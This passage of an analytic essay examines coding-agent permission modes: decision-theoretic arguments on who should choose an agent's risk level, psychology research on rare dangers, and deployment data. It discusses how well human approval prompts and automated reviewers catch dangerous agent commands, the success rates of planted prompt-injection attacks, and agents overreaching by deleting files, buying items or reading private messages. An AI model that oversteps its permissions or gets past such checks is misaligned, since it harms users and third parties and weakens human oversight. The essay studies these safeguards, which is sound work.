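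Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, partly because attitudes to risk are hard to measure. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose the safe response to an epidemic when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Similarly, users might accept more risk if a warning dialog described approval prompts as $2,000 of lost time than if it described bypass mode as a $2,000 bonus. General self-descriptions, such as "I avoid risks", are more reliable but only precise enough to sort people into a few groups.

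Copying users' attitudes would also mean changing how current models behave. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payoff and a fifty-fifty gamble. Most of the newest models chose the option with the higher average payoff. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. The tests did not include small chances of extreme losses, so we can infer little from them about how these models would treat a danger like the programmer's.

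The tool model has a built-in override. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with three sample portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, whose worst losses ranged from 14% for the conservative one to 44% for the aggressive one. None consisted entirely of shares. A saver who wants only shares can easily buy them elsewhere, but a programmer may have fewer alternatives.

### On whose behalf the agent takes risks

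A user and a developer can see the same gamble differently. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent should decide as a proxy for its user or for those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer whose software will face this choice a hundred times can expect to save 150 people by always choosing the gamble, compared with 100 by always choosing the certain rescue. The chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 in total is below 0.5%. For the designer, caution in each case almost guarantees a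 worse total, so Thoma concludes that a designer's proxy should be risk-neutral.

The same reasoning counts against a user's taste for risk. If 10,000 programmers with the example's odds use bypass mode, they save $20 million a year and lose about $49 million to disasters. Each programmer is gambling, but the group is almost certain to take a large net loss. This assumes, as Thoma's calculation does, that the disasters are independent. If every copy of the agent shared a flaw, the group's yearly total would be uncertain too.

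The aggregate argument is weaker here than in the rescue case because each programmer who loses $98,000 chose to risk it, while nobody at the accidents chose to face the rescue centre's gamble. Buchak would let people take bigger gambles than a fair social policy would choose for them, because they are the ones who will be worse off if they lose. The total losses of willing gamblers give a developer a good reason to check that they really are willing, but only a weak reason to stop them.

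Thoma sees problems with both answers. If agents copy their users' attitudes, the overall results will almost certainly be worse, and it seems unfair to blame designers for that. If designers decide, they gain control over choices that used to belong to individuals, and users have to live with decisions they would not have made. She also points out that a compulsory setting is paternalistic only if the choice was the user's to make. She says people who believe it was should want risk settings that users can adjust.

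### Caution as the default

Often the developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle far worse. Ice would do little good but no harm. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks someone choosing for the acquaintance should use ice.

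Her Risk Principle generalises this. When deciding for someone else, people should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless they know the person has a different attitude, in which case they should use that one. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy it for a stranger, but if most people would take a risk, that is no reason to impose it on a stranger who may be unwilling to take it.

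Clatterbuck and colleagues write that Buchak gives no justification for this asymmetry, but she offers one in her 2017 paper. She argues that any choice that turns out worse than an alternative needs defending, and that the defence must be stronger when the person ends up badly off. Someone in agony, for instance, is owed a better defence than "it might have been a spasm".

They also object that the principle undervalues lost gains. A client whose adviser is too timid loses a chance at money she wanted, and it isn't obvious why that should matter much less than losing money she already had. Suppose the true danger of bypass mode were 1 in 80,000 a session. The programmer would then gain about $760 a year on average by using it, but a developer that weighed the risk with r(p) = p² wouldn't let her. Across 10,000 such users, this would cost $7.6 million a year. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible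 Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further and argues that taking a risk for someone else is sometimes permissible even when it doesn't maximise expected utility. She finds this easiest to justify when all the options are bad, which is rarely true for someone choosing a permission mode.

For permission modes, the principle supports a cautious default until the developer knows what the user wants. But the developer can't infer that just from the user turning on bypass mode. A user with a k of 0.3 who knows the odds could make that choice, and so could a user with a k of 3 who thinks the odds are ten times better than they are. To infer a user's attitude to risk from the choice, the developer also has to know what she believes the odds are.

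Even then, philosophers disagree about whether it must defer to her. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even when those people are rational and fully informed. The question remains open, and at a conference in July Buchak (2026) was still presenting ways to fill in a principle for both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

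### When a taste for risk is reckless

Buchak distinguishes attitudes to risk that are coherent from those that are also reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent but gives the worst case too much weight. Buchak doesn't specify exactly where attitudes become unreasonable, and she leaves open whether others should defer to the unreasonable ones.

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, an AI financial assistant that puts all of a client's money into Powerball tickets. They doubt that a developer should offer such an assistant, but say that no general rule can determine when an attitude to risk becomes reckless, because that depends on the stakes and the setting. Their comparison with driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit is less helpful for a user who endangers only herself, because speed limits also protect other people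 on the road.

A better comparison may be the risks people take in their own lives. Buchak's main example of a gamble is a person who leaves a dull, stable job for a start-up, with a 20% chance of ending up in unpleasant work and barely getting by. Few people would call that unreasonable, and nobody expects the employer to stop her from leaving. A programmer who accepts a 4.9% yearly chance of losing $98,000 to gain $2,000 is getting a much worse deal, but the possible loss isn't obviously more serious. If her attitude is reckless, it must be because she stands to gain so little, and she is usually the best judge of what her time is worth.

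A developer is also a poor judge of what counts as reckless, because it has its own attitude to risk. It may fear a lawsuit or a bad headline more than its users fear losing their files. Before claiming that no reasonable person would accept a setting, it should check what people choose when they know the risk figures. If security engineers who have read the incident reports routinely run bypass mode on their own machines, the claim is false.

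## Experiments on rare dangers and approval prompts

To correct users' mistakes about risk, a developer has to know which mistakes they make. Users might ignore a danger of 1 in 20,000, or they might worry about it far too much. Psychologists have produced both reactions in the laboratory, partly by varying whether people read the odds or learned them from experience. More recently, experimenters have tested whether people stop an agent when it asks permission to do something it shouldn't.

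### When people read the odds

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured how strongly stated probabilities influence choices. Twenty-five graduate students each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the average loss from that gamble is $4.

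Tversky and Kahneman summarised these choices with a weighting function. On their account, people multiply the value of a loss not by its probability p but by a weight:

w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a 0.1% chance gets about 0.8%, eight times the actual probability. Likely losses get too little weight, so a 50% chance counts as about 45%. But Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only between 5% and 95%, and they tested nothing rarer than 1%. The figure for 0.1% is therefore an extrapolation, and applying the formula to a danger of 1 in 20,000 would be little better than guessing.

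Weights like these can make people refuse risks that would pay off on average. Suppose the true chance of a disaster in bypass mode were 1 in 100,000 per session, or about 1% a year for the freelance programmer. If a disaster would cost her $100,000, she would still gain about $1,000 a year on average. But if she gave that 1% chance a weight of 4%, the possible net loss of $98,000 would count for about $3,900, nearly twice the $2,000 she stands to gain, so she would probably refuse.

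She would not necessarily be making a mistake. The students knew the odds, and the weights describe how much a loss influences a choice, not how likely someone thinks it is. For a 1% danger, the effect is about the same as a k of 4 in the last section's version of Buchak's formula, which is a very cautious attitude but perhaps a legitimate one.

### When people have to find out for themselves

People often have to make risky choices without being told the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a set of small gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making a single choice for real money.

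In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. Each group had only 25 students per problem.

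Part of the explanation is that the students stopped clicking early, typically after about 15 draws, or seven per button. A loss with a 10% chance on each draw has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied went on to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also seemed to matter more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

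Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that Hertwig and colleagues' finding was about statistics, not psychology. When they reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices fitted Tversky and Kahneman's theory. In their replication, 46 students very accurately estimated the frequencies they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error did not fully explain the finding.

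A later review supports parts of both positions. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The description-experience gap averaged about 10 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, but when both were risky it nearly disappeared on one of the review's two measures. Small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained even in experiments that almost eliminated sampling error.

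The dispute matters for paternalism because the two explanations call for different remedies. If Fox and Hadar are mostly right, people who ignore a rare danger may be reasoning quite well from too little data, and a developer can give them more. If people discount rare events even after seeing them occur at their true rate, information may help less.

### Six months without an accident

Hertwig and colleagues cite backing up a hard drive as a decision that people usually make from experience. A user who has run an agent for six months without an accident is in much the same position, because she has a long record of safe sessions but probably no figure for the risk. A student who drew seven times from the 10% gamble had a 52% chance of seeing the loss at least once. The freelance programmer would have to work for nearly fifteen years to have the same chance of seeing a disaster.

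Her case also has both features that widened the gap in the review by Wulff and colleagues. The danger is very rare, and one of her options, closer checking, is fairly safe. She is therefore likely to give the danger too little weight, and more so after six months without an incident than on the day she accepted the warning.

However, the laboratory results may not carry over exactly. Olschewski and colleagues (2023) note in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that researchers have mostly used a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and see the results as numbers. A programmer can also learn from near misses. If she stops the agent just before it overwrites the wrong folder, she learns about the danger without losing any files. She will see fewer near misses in bypass mode, because the agent doesn't pause for her approval.

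In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some specific causes regardless of how common those causes were. A programmer who has just read a widely shared story about a wiped disk could easily overestimate the danger from her own agent in the same way. She might then ignore that danger a few months later, even though the agent hasn't changed.

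### One trip or fifty years of trips

People may take a rare danger more seriously if they see how it accumulates. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this on 79 people, mostly students. Some read that a single car trip carries about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Others read that over 40,000 trips, or about fifty years of driving, the chances are about 1% and 33%.

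Of the people who saw the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, compared with 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures. More of the people who saw the lifetime figures also supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags (78%, compared with 54%). Some users who understand the cumulative danger of an agent might likewise welcome limits on their own choices.

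However, each set of figures came with an argument. People who saw the single-trip risk also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the others read that belts were "quite important". So the experiment can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the arguments. It also measured only what people expected to do.

Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, followed up with 285 people, some of whom watched or heard announcements about lifetime risk. Several attitudes improved, and people reported wearing seat belts more often. But reported use rose more after a drink-driving film that never mentioned seat belts than after either radio version of the lifetime message. Observers found that actual use had risen dramatically, but Schwalm and Slovic could not attribute the rise to any particular message.

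For an agent, the equivalent would be to state the risk as "about 1 in 20 a year" instead of "1 in 20,000 a session", though the yearly figure would overstate the danger to someone who needs bypass mode for one afternoon.

People may not pay attention to a risk even when they are given a clear figure for it. Slovic and colleagues also describe a game in which players ran a farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each hazard had the same average loss, and each policy cost $500. Among the players, 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function implies the opposite pattern. One possible reason for the difference is that their students had only the gamble to think about, while the farm players had many other decisions to make. Slovic and colleagues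 suggest that people can worry about only so many things, and that dangers with probabilities near zero are the obvious ones to ignore. A programmer trying to fix a bug is probably more like the farm players, because the programmer also has other things to think about.

Users may also accept the figure but think it applies to somebody else. Slovic and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% to 90% of drivers in several countries rated themselves better than average. The psychologist Neil Weinstein later used the term "unrealistic optimism" for the wider tendency to think misfortunes are more likely to happen to other people.

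Some of this optimism could be accurate, though. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 users, a disaster would cost $44,000 on average, but the 80 with backups would be right to think they would lose less.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Approval prompts are meant to work even if users don't know how likely a dangerous command is, since a user only has to recognise one when she sees it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people do this. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

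The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers did worse on the commands that got past the reviewer, catching 5% of those compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Adding a human to an automated check may therefore help less than their separate catch rates suggest.

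Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

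The testers had little reason to be careful, since they were not working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Research on browser warnings gives some idea of how much this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. People guarding their own files would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, but even if real stakes tripled their catch rate, they would stop only about 41% of the commands.

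Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison favored the reviewer in two ways. First, it used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to classify than ambiguous ones. On real cases of overreach, an earlier version of the reviewer had missed 17%. Second, the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate Anthropic test, however, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands, so it did not get its score by blocking everything.

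Approval prompts still look unreliable despite these limitations. The setting and the choice of commands can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, and in real use people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Users in manual mode can therefore misjudge their risk too. Someone who chose it to be safe may unknowingly face much the same danger as someone who chose bypass mode.

### Rules written in advance

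Users could also decide ahead of time what an agent may do, when no action is waiting for their approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 Americans who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, for tasks including email, calendar management and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond it.

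Some participants approved or refused all 18 actions. Others saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The rest wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information.

Participants who decided on each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so the rules decided very little in advance. When the assistant asked, the rule writers approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who decided on each action. The rule writers may have trusted the assistant more because they had already set its limits, but the experiment can't confirm that. They felt no less in control than the other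 participants.

Some approvals may have been reasonable, because Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, even if the user was glad of it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example. The session also lasted only about eleven minutes and put nobody's money or files at risk. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result held among the 94 participants who joined before then.

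The participants who saw only flagged actions provide the most useful evidence about overrides. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but the participants then approved 46% of them. If the software had refused every flagged action instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Blocking those necessary actions might be justified to prevent a database leak, but it is harder to justify to prevent the purchase of a $25 lounge pass.

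Choosing "never" more often would have helped participants in some cases. Every private-information action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what would happen that day, which is a good reason to choose "ask". A developer could help by showing users what each rule would have done in their own recent sessions.

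### How browsers got people to stop

Security researchers were once similarly pessimistic about browser warnings. In one early experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one could later say what it was about. Akhawe and Felt looked at what people did outside the laboratory, using 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in May and June 2013.

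| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Malware and phishing, both browsers | 9% to 23% |
| Unverified website identity, Firefox | 33% |
| Unverified website identity, Chrome | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded most kinds of warning, and accuracy is probably part of the reason. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas a browser often fails to verify a website's identity just because the server is misconfigured. Chrome also repeated its identity warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered an exception by default. An agent's approval prompts resemble the worst of these warnings because they appear many times a day and nearly always concern something harmless.

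The design of the warning also made a large difference. In a laboratory study of 100 people that Akhawe and Felt describe, 90% clicked through Firefox 2's identity warning on their bank's website, but 55% clicked through the redesigned warning in Firefox 3. In another study, simulated phishing attacks fooled 90% of people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's more intrusive warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's warning.

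These improvements don't prove that people understood the danger better. In 2013, users needed three clicks to get past Firefox's identity warning and one to get past Chrome's. If the extra clicks were what deterred people, Firefox was relying on friction more than information, which Mill would have accepted less readily. But there is some evidence that people were thinking, since about a fifth of those who bypassed Firefox's warning unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent.

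Past experience can lead users to ignore even an accurate warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings and that their browsing history affected which ones they heeded. A user may reasonably trust a site that has never caused trouble, even though an attacker could have taken it over that morning. Users could likewise trust an agent with a clean record just after a risky update.

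According to Akhawe and Felt, when an attack was certainly under way, browsers showed an error page that users could not bypass. Browsers let users continue only when the alarm might be false. Applied to agents, this policy would support refusing an action outright when it is almost certainly an attack, and asking the user about the rest. Expertise would not be a reliable reason to exempt someone from the warnings, because Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled users ignored them more often. Some may have known that the alarm was false, but others may have been overconfident.

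### When a prompt fails

It is tempting to conclude from the tester experiment that users can't be trusted with permission settings. But suppose a developer took bypass mode away from the freelance programmer and sent her back to approving each command. She can expect 0.05 disasters a year, and we can again suppose that each would cost her $100,000. If she catches dangerous commands at the testers' rate, and automated review costs her $200 a year in lost time, as in the earlier example, the two kinds of check compare like this:

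| Check | Disasters prevented | Average loss avoided per year | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | 13.6% | $680 | $2,000 |
| Automated review | 89% | $4,450 | $200 |

Compulsory prompts would leave her $1,320 a year worse off than bypass mode, even with a great deal at stake, while automated review would leave her $4,250 better off. The prompt's failure is therefore a strong reason to build the automated reviewer and make it the default, and a reason not to force anyone back to prompts.

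A better check can still involve the user. If one of 1,000 commands is dangerous, a user who spends ten seconds reading each will need nearly three hours. A reviewer that flags 0.4% of harmless commands and 89% of dangerous ones would send her about five, and nearly one in five of its flags would be right. She would have far more reason to read them. Yan's participants still approved almost half of the overreach that the model flagged, so fewer prompts may not be enough. Asking users about larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual commands, though this may be because plans need changing more often.

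Making the reviewer compulsory would need a further argument. On these figures, it costs more than it saves for anyone who would lose less than about $4,500 in a disaster. Anthropic's testers failed at a task, but they never had the chance to refuse automated review, so the experiments can't show that such a person is wrong to decline it.

How much a compulsory reviewer helps also depends on the agent it reviews. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to simulate attacks that planted malicious instructions in what an agent reads. Against three of Anthropic's models, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time in bypass mode and never in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with automated review. In this test, a compulsory reviewer would have stopped about 1 attack in 1,100 against the Anthropic models and about 13 in 100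 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were new to all the models tested, but their designers had tuned them against an older Anthropic model, so attacks tuned against the newer models might succeed more often.

An override can protect a user who underestimates the danger after months without an accident, but it also can't help one who overestimates it. For example, someone who read about a wiped disk might now spend $2,000 worth of time a year approving commands on a machine that holds nothing important. An accurate estimate of the risk could help both users, if they noticed it and believed it.

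Browser makers learned which warnings worked by recording millions of real decisions. An agent developer could similarly show randomly chosen users different versions of the bypass-mode warning and record whether their choices differ. One version might give the risk per session, another the risk per year, and a third the yearly risk along with the date of the user's last backup.

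## What users choose and what developers refuse in deployed agents

Several agent companies have also begun to publish figures from their records of what people do on real projects. These figures cover far more work than any laboratory experiment. But each company decides what to count and what to release, and many of the figures come from announcements of an automated reviewer that the company wants people to adopt.

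### How often people say yes

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of its requests over one week. Kiro asked before 15.8% of its actions, so users refused roughly 1 action in 220. The approval rate nearly matches the 97% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's prompts in mid-2026.

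Anthropic takes its figure as a sign that many users approve requests reflexively, but an approval rate depends mainly on how many requests deserve a refusal. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of them. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve most requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it saw inside the company. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report a rate of about 96% for Cursor, another coding agent. The comparison is rough because the products send different actions for review, but a human approval rate of 97% is not alarming in itself. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

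Users do object to what agents do, but usually at other moments. For example, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their instructions. Objecting afterwards works well for bad code, which the agent can rewrite, but doesn't help if the agent has already emailed a client.

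### Sessions with the checks off

About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. In Kiro, 13.4% started with a similar option that trusts every tool. Giri and Raina write that many users turned it on after getting too many approval prompts.

Other users have loosened the checks without choosing bypass mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that approves shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of active users who let the agent run nearly any shell command without asking was either about 48% or about 24%. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this, since Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad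 rules among "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI.

Nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the sessions put anything at risk. If four-fifths of the bypass sessions ran in the sealed containers Anthropic recommends, about 5% of all sessions ran unchecked on an exposed machine, compared with 20% if only one-fifth did. The difference matters for policy because, in the earlier example of the customer database, withdrawing bypass mode from everyone saved money overall only if more than about a third of users could harm others. Anthropic may be able to find out how many sessions were exposed, since Claude Code already looks for a recognised sandbox when someone tries to start bypass mode with administrator rights.

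The session count also doesn't show how many people are involved, because a few heavy users could account for most of the 25%. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, but that includes anyone who did so even once, perhaps with a hurried click.

The records also can't show whether users wanted more risk or just fewer prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Anthropic counted its sessions before it made automated review the default, and Amazon published its figures on the day it released automated review for Kiro. At the time, turning off the checks was an obvious way to work without interruptions. If the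 share of bypass sessions drops sharply now that automated review gives users a less tedious alternative, most of those users probably just wanted fewer prompts. Those who still choose bypass mode are more likely to have chosen the risk deliberately. Both companies could test this by publishing the same figures again.

### Trust that grows with use

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the study, puts the share at over 40% among experienced users. Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because this growth was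 smooth across model releases, Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

Growing trust is one explanation for the extra autonomy. Anthropic mentions another in the text of The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting it to suit preferences they already had. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more trusting ones among the experienced users.

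Even genuine trust is weak evidence that the agent deserves it, because at the freelance programmer's odds, about 96% of users would get through 750 sessions without a disaster.

Experienced users still pay attention, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as interrupting more often during complex tasks. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole. That is a sensible way to catch an agent drifting off its task, but not to catch a single irreversible command.

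### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often the agent did serious damage under manual approval and under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

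These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how likely any given session is to end badly. They also aren't quite enough to conclude that automated review is safer per session, because Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged each kind of session. If, hypothetically, it flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automated ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automated ones. Users also chose their own modes, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so mistakes in the manual sessions may have been able to do more damage.

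The comparison leaves out bypass mode, which developers would most need to know about before overriding a user's choice. It also doesn't separate harm to the user, such as deleting their own test record from a database, from harm to other people, such as deleting someone's medical appointment.

### What 203 agent users said

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 coding agent users in August and September. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading secrets, contacting outside services and running destructive commands. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share who did so was highest for internet access and outside services (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

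People who check an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful about its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reading the finished code would not reveal that the agent had copied a password somewhere while writing it.

Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high in the first group after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear more stories and approve more commands. This is discouraging for a developer that hopes to rely on warnings, but it isn't decisive.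 The question covered problems such as passwords left in generated code, and someone can know about those without knowing how often an agent wipes a disk.

The survey's findings are more troubling when third parties bear the risk. About half the respondents worked on projects with sensitive data, and 32% worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven action types, this last group reported approving actions without close review more often than the others. The people who rely on those systems presumably had no say in how closely the actions were reviewed.

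Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy respondents gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from writing documentation to security. Differences between people explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between the kinds of work only 2%. Those who gave more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards to make up for it. This consistency could reflect personal attitudes to risk, but many respondents may just have had a habit, since someone with a considered taste for risk would still be more careful with a hospital's records than with a test script. The survey can't settle this, because the remaining 70% of the variation could include people who do adjust to each task in their own way.

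About 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade people to grant more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. A developer that imposed such limits would often be giving users what they asked for.

The respondents were volunteers, mostly from a LinkedIn campaign and a paid survey platform. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable. They also relied on respondents' own reports of what they did, and someone who approves commands without thinking may not remember how often they do it.

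### What Claude Code refuses

Claude Code lets nearly anyone who accepts a warning use bypass mode, and Anthropic refuses it only in narrow cases. One is running the mode with full administrator rights outside a recognised sandbox, where a mistaken command can damage the operating system and every account on the machine. On a shared server this would harm other people, while on a personal laptop the user mostly endangers herself. The rule is a small burden in either case, because she seldom needs administrator rights for tasks like fixing a login page.

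When a session enters auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code also suspends any user-written rule that would approve almost every command, and it restores the rule when the session leaves that mode. This differs from an override because the user's own choices conflict. She asked for an automated reviewer, but she also wrote a rule that would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching it. According to Anthropic, many people wrote such rules for convenience while approving commands by hand. Auto mode spares them most prompts anyway, so they lose little of what they wanted from the rule.

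In September 2026, Anthropic listed six kinds of action that no Claude Code mode approves automatically, not even bypass mode. Most of these exceptions follow from a decision the user or her organisation has already made. For example, Claude Code still asks for approval when the user has written a rule telling it to ask, or when her employer requires approval for a connection to an outside service. It also can't answer for her when the agent asks her a question. Anthropic's judgement most clearly prevailed over the user's in the prompt that appears before the agent deletes a critical folder, such as her home folder.

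The automated reviewer in auto mode blocks far more by default, including cancelling other people's jobs on a shared computing cluster, merging code that no human has approved, and posting personal data in public. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only with a specific approval. In Anthropic's example, a user who wants to overwrite shared history has to name the branch as well as the action, and her approval normally covers only one overwrite. This is close to Millum and Bromwich's view that consent grants only what both sides take it to grant.

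Anthropic is more hesitant to refuse whole modes, even where other people have a lot at stake. For organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, it has changed the default to manual mode, but auto mode and bypass mode remain available. This leaves the choice with the organisation, which at least has legal duties to its patients that a freelancer might not have.

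### A forced prompt with an off switch

Anthropic changed its treatment of critical folders in the autumn of 2026:

| Where the agent tries to delete a critical folder | September 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
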